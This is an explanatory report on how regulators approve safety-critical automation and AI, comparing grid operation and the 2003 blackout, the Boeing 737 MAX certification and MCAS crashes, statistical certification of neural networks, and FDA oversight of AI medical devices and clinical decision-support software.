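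NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, has said that understanding both the benefits and the risks of AI will be critical as utilities adopt it more widely. NERC is a founding member of SAFERai.power, a project of the research institute EPRI to help utilities assess AI systems before using them in critical operations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the project plans to classify systems by their degree of autonomy and provide templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities.

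Utilities that use AI must still meet NERC's approved standards, which are binding, unlike the joint guidance and the EPRI project. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's article, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. This leaves utilities to decide who approves a model and how to track its updates. In Europe, the AI Act also covers some AI used in critical infrastructure.

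NERC has moved faster on the electricity that AI consumes. In September 2025 it issued an alert about data centres and other large computing sites, which can destabilise the grid if they disconnect suddenly. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, after finding that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load it examined would behave during a disturbance (SAN, *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*). That November it proposed requirements for these sites to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposal came 14 months after the first alert and still needed FERC's approval.

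### The operator as a safeguard

In American control rooms, operators certified by NERC make the major decisions, and the joint guidance also relies on human oversight. But FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 were also certified, and they did not cut off customers to protect the grid, though they had the authority and about an hour to do it.

FirstEnergy's operators also received warnings by telephone. At 2:32, the neighbouring utility American Electric Power asked about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. American Electric Power called again at 3:19, after its equipment had confirmed the disconnection, and got the same answer. The operator of a nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings. Even after 3:45, when FirstEnergy's staff had begun to see that they were in trouble, one of them suspected that the neighbour "must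 have lost some major stuff". People who are meant to check a machine may instead trust it over warnings from others.

Better information alone might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have averted the wider blackout. That was 22% of the area's demand that day, but only 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts lost. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely, and its emergency plan involved sending staff out to do it. An operator would also have had to decide to cut off that much demand without being certain that a wider blackout would otherwise follow.

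A human operator can therefore be an adequate safeguard when conditions deteriorate slowly, as they did in the hour after 3:05 p.m., if the operator has independent information, emergency training and a quick way to act. But no operator could have stopped the cascade in the seven minutes after the Sammis–Star line failed.

AI could make the slow phase harder to supervise. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped issuing alarms, which an attentive operator might have found odd on a busy afternoon. A model that has drifted may instead keep producing plausible recommendations, and an operator who sees only the data the model uses will struggle to spot the error. If the model also handles most routine decisions, operators may have less practice when they need to overrule it.

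Automatic load shedding avoids some of these problems because, like a broker's order limits, it responds to simple measurements and doesn't depend on how operators or their software assess the situation. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load as voltages fell around Cleveland and Akron. But the relays that spread the blackout were also automatic safeguards, and most worked as designed. The Task Force found that utilities had not coordinated the settings of their relays and load-shedding equipment to limit a cascade, so devices that protected individual lines and generators helped bring down the grid.

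## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Few products face stricter approval before use than airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Like Knight Capital's order router, MCAS was conventional automation.

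### Hazard classes and the one-in-a-billion target

A manufacturer starts by listing what each system does and what would happen if it failed or operated at the wrong time. It puts each of these failures into a class according to the harm it could do. The class determines how rare the failure must be, as in this summary of American and European guidance:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
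|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators also prohibit designs in which a single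 fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

The manufacturer must then show that its design meets these limits. For hardware, it combines the measured failure rates of parts with laboratory and flight tests. Software does not wear out and has no comparable failure rate, so manufacturers follow an industry standard called DO-178. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code, with stricter checks for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate.

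### Delegation to Boeing's staff

The FAA delegates some of the checking of this evidence to manufacturers. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees can approve documents on the agency's behalf. The FAA therefore does not need to employ specialists in every part of every aircraft, and manufacturers do not have to wait for them, but the employees are checking their own company's work.

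The most detailed account of how this worked for the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans (87%) to Boeing. That share alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since the FAA could have kept the most dangerous items for itself. It did at first keep approval of two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

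### One sensor and a stronger MCAS

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled near a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings before settling on MCAS. When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

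The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor reads falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours. MCAS would then activate wrongly at the same rate, which is acceptable for a major failure but 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic one. If MCAS had needed both sensors to agree, and they failed independently, the probability of both failing in the same hour would have been 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures.

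Boeing did not rate a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. The danger depended on how quickly pilots reacted. According to Boeing's records, they typically took about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years without telling the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules banned designs in which a single fault could be catastrophic.

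Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That earlier version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

Boeing then made the MAX version of MCAS more powerful. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near stalls at low speed, managers allowed MCAS to operate at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. This quadrupled the power of a function that one faulty sensor could trigger. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the change.

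### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this plan.

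On the day managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly described the function to the FAA as new, and that FAA staff had observed the more powerful version during test flights. According to a review by regulators from several countries, the FAA knew about MCAS, but separate groups received the information in fragments and nobody put them together, which could reconcile the two accounts. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.

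### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a falsely high reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the stabiliser's movement and told the crew to cut its electrical power. They landed safely, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, on the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the new crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

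Boeing's first bulletin to pilots and the FAA's emergency directive, both issued within ten days of the Lion Air crash, did not mention MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

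In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff found gaps in Boeing's information about MCAS but no breach of the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Its evidence indicates that the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours was strict enough, but that the FAA applied it to a hazard class Boeing had chosen, without having the simulator result that cast doubt on that choice.

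### The 2020 reforms and the return of delegation

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each steep angle, and never to move the stabiliser further than pilots could counteract with the control column. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It addresses several of the failures directly:

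- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a safety assessment.
- The FAA must approve the employees whom a manufacturer appoints to act for it.

Since then, the FAA has again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) returned part of this power, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been able to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whichever of the two issued the certificates. This comparison was useful,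 but it concerned how well Boeing builds aircraft, whereas the fault in MCAS lay in the design. Boeing has not gained the power to certify its own designs, as the trade magazine Airways pointed out.

The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself. When it certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and the crew's likely reactions. Certification took almost a decade, partly because of this closer review and partly because Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

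### How much testing a safety claim needs

A regulator might hope to avoid arguments about hazard classes by testing the finished system for long enough. Suppose that a system has a failure rate of p per hour and runs for n hours. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has in fact never failed, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

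(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one in a billion hours, the engineer needs three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion.

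The same calculation applies to road deaths. RAND, an American research organisation, counted 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no worse. The engineering article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from RAND's 2016 study. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require only about 3.9 million miles. Driverless taxis have since begun to build up a record on public roads, but a developer who wants approval before use cannot wait for such a record.

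Aircraft engineers avoid the three billion hours of testing by analysing the design. Showing that a sensor fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a laboratory can spread over many sensors. The engineers then calculate how often two sensors would fail together. This calculation relies on assumptions, in particular that the parts fail independently and that the engineers have understood what each failure would do. With MCAS, Boeing misjudged what a failure would do.

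### Why neural networks strain the method

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output using millions or billions of numbers learned in training. An engineer reviewing conventional code can find the lines that make an aircraft descend and compare them with the written requirement, but a neural network has no line of code that defines a runway. Testing every part of the program also helps little, because the network runs the same multiplications for every image, whether its answer is right or wrong.

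Researchers have tried to replace code inspection with mathematical proof. One team proved safety properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance network with about 300 neurons, the simple units that make up a network. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and require full access to the network.

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, contrast this with conventional software, repeating a 2011 claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The MAX fits this claim only in a narrow sense, because the code responded to a high sensor reading as its designers intended, but the response they had specified was dangerous. Tracing code to requirements does not reveal that a requirement is wrong, and checking a trained network against a bad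 specification would not reveal the error either.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their supervision, but not the higher level of systems that operate with little or no human intervention. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework in the first to each branch of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

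In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal. It acknowledged that developers may be unable to specify a trained system's behaviour fully through requirements, as they would for conventional software. It therefore wants evidence about the training data as well as the finished model, and monitoring after the system enters service. For AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, EASA suggests a simpler route in which a tool may not need approval if someone independently verifies every output. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews were in the loop, but nobody had prepared them for that role.

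In the United States, the FAA set out its approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap, a plan of work that imposes no requirements. The agency distinguishes between models that stay fixed after training and models that continue to learn in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. Machine-learning systems must still meet the general safety rules for aircraft, including the limit on catastrophic failures, but it is difficult to find evidence that they do.

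### A proposal to certify AI statistically

Levy and Perl argue that AI laws require "acceptable risk" without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. In April 2026 they proposed a two-stage procedure. A regulator first sets a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which a system must meet it. The developer then tests the system statistically, and the system receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

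For a network that recognises pedestrians, the test would work as follows:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
2. Record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
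4. Use the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would cause an error.
5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The tester needs no access to the network's internal numbers and can repeat the test after every update. Anyone with the same system and conditions could check the certificate, which they could not do with a developer's description of its own safety procedures. On small networks like the collision-avoidance one, where an exact count is possible, the estimates came within 1% of the true values in under 16 minutes.

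The proposal's main example is an emergency braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl describe how they would certify it but give no measured results, and certification appears impossible under their own formula. They calculate the margin in the last step with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(100) ÷ 2t² images for a margin of t at 99% confidence. The margin cannot exceed the permitted failure rate, so t is at most 10⁻⁹ and the test needs at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years, even before it made any altered copies.

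The table compares this with counting failures, for the case where no failures occur. The figures are slightly higher than the 3/n rule gives because they use 99% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Images under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

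Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. A less conservative formula would help with this, but the bell curve creates a separate problem. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while in a sample of 1,000 scores only one or two would normally lie beyond three. The sample may therefore fit the middle of the curve well but provide no evidence about the far end, where the dangerous errors are. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow range of inputs on which a network fails badly, and that a certificate does not cover conditions outside the agreed range.

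Another weakness is that the test starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in a clear picture. It measures how often disturbing an image makes a correct answer wrong, which is only part of a braking system's failure rate. The result also has to be converted from errors per image into failures per hour, and a camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before.

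The first stage of the proposal does not depend on this method. A public limit would force a regulator to admit that some failures are acceptable and let others dispute the number. But aviation could base its limit on decades of accidents, and Levy and Perl accept that many uses of AI have no such record. A limit would also still allow the mistake that Boeing made. MCAS might have passed if the agreed conditions had included small errors in the sensor reading but not a completely wrong reading.

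Direct counting is practical for less demanding limits. A regulator that would accept one serious error in 1,000 scans could ask the maker of a scan-reading program for about 4,600 independent cases without such an error, and would not need to assume a bell curve. The cases would have to resemble those the program will read in hospitals, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

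## Medical software that changes after approval

A safety test applies only to the version tested, which is a problem for software that its maker expects to retrain. Retraining a program that reads X-rays on each new batch of images may improve it, but can also introduce errors that the previous version did not make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers submit their planned changes with the product, so one review can cover both.

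### Routes to market

In American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A device that needs review reaches the market by one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety.
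- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA can control with general rules and some special requirements.
- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route, mainly for devices that could do the most harm. The maker must show that its own device is safe and effective, without relying on likeness to another.

Nearly all AI-enabled devices take the first route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances among the 1,247 devices then on the FDA's public list, or 96%. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 1,614 entries by the update of 4 September 2026, with 76% of them in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the previous year's total at 1,451. These figures cover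 authorised products, not the hospitals that use them, and exclude software that the law exempts from review.

### The predetermined change control plan

A maker must normally file a new submission with the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, gives the agency's non-binding recommendations for these plans.

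A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the maker expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and not release the change.
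3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against some groups of patients, and then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The protocol must keep test data away from the people and programs that train the model. The FDA also generally wants the test data to come from several sites that did not supply training data, because a model can learn the peculiarities of one hospital's equipment and then do badly elsewhere.

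Each new version has to be compared with both the last version and the original. Suppose a protocol allowed each update to lower sensitivity by up to one percentage point. After ten updates, a program that began by finding 90% of cases might find only 80%, despite passing every test. Comparing it with the original would show the decline.

Plans may cover better performance on the same kind of data, new makes of scanner, or use in patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. They may not change the device's intended use. Changes to its "indications", the conditions and patients it is for, are also mostly excluded, although FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the agency left some "wiggle room". Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review. If a maker departs from its plan, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can ask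 a court to stop its sale or order its seizure.

The FDA is willing to consider plans under which a device retrains itself automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set firm limits on what can change. A model tuned to each hospital is less likely to fail everywhere at once, but the maker must then test and monitor many versions instead of one. When hospitals share a single version, the harm from a bad update depends largely on how quickly the maker can withdraw it, and the FDA suggests that plans cover a return to the previous version.

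Congress also required a rival seeking clearance to use the version the FDA reviewed as its predicate (the device it compares its own with), not a version the maker has since changed under its plan. This stops unreviewed versions from becoming the standard for new products, but it may also let a rival match an older and weaker version until the improved one has its own review.

### An X-ray program retrained on new images

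One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue, so a tube it misses will still be seen, but later. The maker's plan covers retraining the model to find more misplaced tubes and making it work with additional X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so suppose that the original program finds 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%. The protocol requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above that target. The maker retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 new X-rays that show a misplaced tube, of which it flags 920. The interval is

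0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000) = 0.92 ± 0.017,

or 90.3% to 93.7%, and the update passes. If the maker had tested only 200 such images and the program had flagged 184, the rate would again be 92%, but the interval would run from 88.2% to 95.8% and the update would fail. Collecting the larger sample may be laborious. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, the maker needs about 50,000 X-rays to find 1,000 of them.

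The program also has to avoid too many false alarms, because flagging every image would catch every misplaced tube but would not help sort the queue. The FDA therefore expects the protocol to include a check that an update preserves the features it was not meant to change.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining reaches the 90% target in the planned test | No | The plan covers the change and the maker followed the protocol |
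| The program works equally well with additional X-ray machines | No | The plan covers new machines |
| The maker retrains the model but uses a different method to decide which tubes are really misplaced | Yes | The plan covers the change, but the maker did not follow the protocol |
| The program also flags collapsed lungs | Yes | The plan does not cover this use |
| The program sends its findings directly to patients | Yes | The plan does not cover the risks for these users |

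The third and fifth rows adapt the FDA's examples for ventilator and skin-lesion software. In the fourth row, the FDA supposes that the program detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, and still requires a review. The same accuracy may be adequate for one condition and dangerous for another, because a missed collapsed lung can kill a patient quickly. The plan's original reviewers had no reason to consider collapsed lungs, and, as with the 737 MAX, making a function more powerful requires reassessing the harm its failure could cause.

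### Recalls and clinical testing

A change control plan builds on the evidence that supported the original device, and that evidence is often limited. The 510(k) route does not require makers to test a device prospectively (on patients they enrol and then follow). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical testing were recalled more often. The study matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the agency's public summaries to sort the devices by type of testing: none, tests on existing data, or prospective trials.

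Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled. These accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported testing (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

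This does not show that testing would have prevented the recalls. A device with no test in its public summary may have had one that the maker did not publish. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed them to launch early, but such companies may also sell more units and have more users to report faults. At least 27 of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had little to do with AI. The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

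A newer study points in the same direction but gives weaker support. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. They counted 43 recalls, at a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or a slightly lower rate. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as associated with recall.

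Lee and colleagues recommend prospective testing before clearance, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Their results provide little evidence on whether prospective trials are better than cheaper tests on existing data. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each if they had been tested in a prospective trial, 1.9 if they had been tested on existing data, and 3.4 if no testing was reported. However, a prospective trial can test whether doctors make better decisions with the device, which recall counts do not measure.

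### The Epic sepsis predictor

Recall figures also omit programs that never went through review. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, makes the best-known example, a model that calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

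Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were late with antibiotics or gave none in only 183 of those 843 cases, so the alert added little for most of the others.

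The researchers also calculated how often the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure at Michigan was 63%. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it, and it overhauled the model the following year. The test covered one health system and an old version, so it is not evidence about Epic's current product. But it shows that a maker's own figures can be a poor guide to performance in a hospital that had no part in producing them. No regulator had required an independent test before the model came into wide use.

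### Which software escapes review

Congress exempted some "decision-support" software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind used in a patient's care, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
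3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the program.

The first condition depends on the type of data, not the possible harm. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a continuous monitor's stream of readings counts as a pattern. This may partly explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list, since software that analyses scans can never qualify for the exemption, while software that reads written records often can.

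The fourth condition excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor would be unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. On this basis, a sepsis alarm would probably need review today. Events in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003 support the FDA's concern with time, but they also show that time is not enough, because the operators had an hour and still trusted their software over calls from neighbouring companies.

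A program that is exempt from the FDA's initial review is also exempt from its controls on later changes. Its maker can retrain it and send the new version to every hospital without a plan, a fixed pass mark or a submission to the agency.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The previous guidance, from 2022, had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained that the 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act.

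The FDA still regards a program that gives a specific output as a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. It illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA oversight continues |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
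| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the outcome for developers is the same as an exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw its leniency later. The line between a prediction for the next 24 hours and one for the longer term is also unclear. The two lawyers, who advise device companies, find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. They welcome much of the guidance but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely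 diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), however, finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain.

On the same day, the agency loosened its policy on wellness products. It had earlier warned WHOOP, a maker of wearable sensors, that estimating blood pressure made its product a medical device. A product that makes such estimates can now avoid device regulation if it is non-invasive, low-risk and not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A wellness product may suggest that the wearer see a doctor but may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this distinction to confuse people.

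### Products built on language models

The FDA judges a product that uses a language model by its intended use, the data it analyses and the people who rely on it, and has no separate exemption or route for language models. A language model that summarised a radiologist's written findings could fall on the lenient side of the last pair in the table, provided that a professional reviewed and finalised the summary. If it examined the scan itself, it would be a device. A product that gives patients diagnostic advice would also generally be a device. A general-purpose chatbot would probably not be one if its provider does not intend it for medical use, even if doctors consult it.

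The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI or ran on a large language model. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is of limited help in checking this, because a July 2025 copy did not mark devices that contained language models. The agency said it planned to identify them in a future update.

Language models fit the existing methods badly. A feeding-tube program has one task with a right answer, whereas a model that writes clinical notes can make many kinds of errors, some of them in fluent and plausible sentences. A doctor can ask the model to explain a recommendation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it, which weakens the fourth condition for exemption. Change control is also harder when the maker of a medical product buys access to another company's general-purpose model, because that company's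 updates may change the product without any action by its maker. To follow a change control plan, the maker would need a fixed version of the model, or the right to test each new version before hospitals receive it.

### Delay and weak evidence

Makers object to repeated review because it can delay improvements that would help patients. Suppose hospitals using the feeding-tube program see 200 misplaced tubes a month, and a new version would flag 90% of them instead of 85%. During a six-month review, the old version would miss 60 misplaced tubes that the new one would have caught. A maker that wanted to retrain its model every three months could not wait six months for each review. The change control plan addresses much of this objection, since the FDA examines the method once and the maker can then repeat it.

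Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 requirements for explaining a program's recommendations "virtually impossible to meet", particularly for companies that wanted to protect proprietary algorithms. The 2026 version accepts a more general summary, which makes exemption easier to obtain but gives doctors less information for judging a recommendation. A company that also sells in Europe must prepare for the AI Act's separate requirements.

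Clinicians and researchers who want stronger evidence point out that hospitals bear the consequences when a tool performs worse than its maker claimed. Staff must work through false alarms, and patients may come to harm before anyone notices a pattern. The American Hospital Association has urged health care leaders to watch for gaps in clinical validation (*Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 recall study, said that the FDA should require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work".

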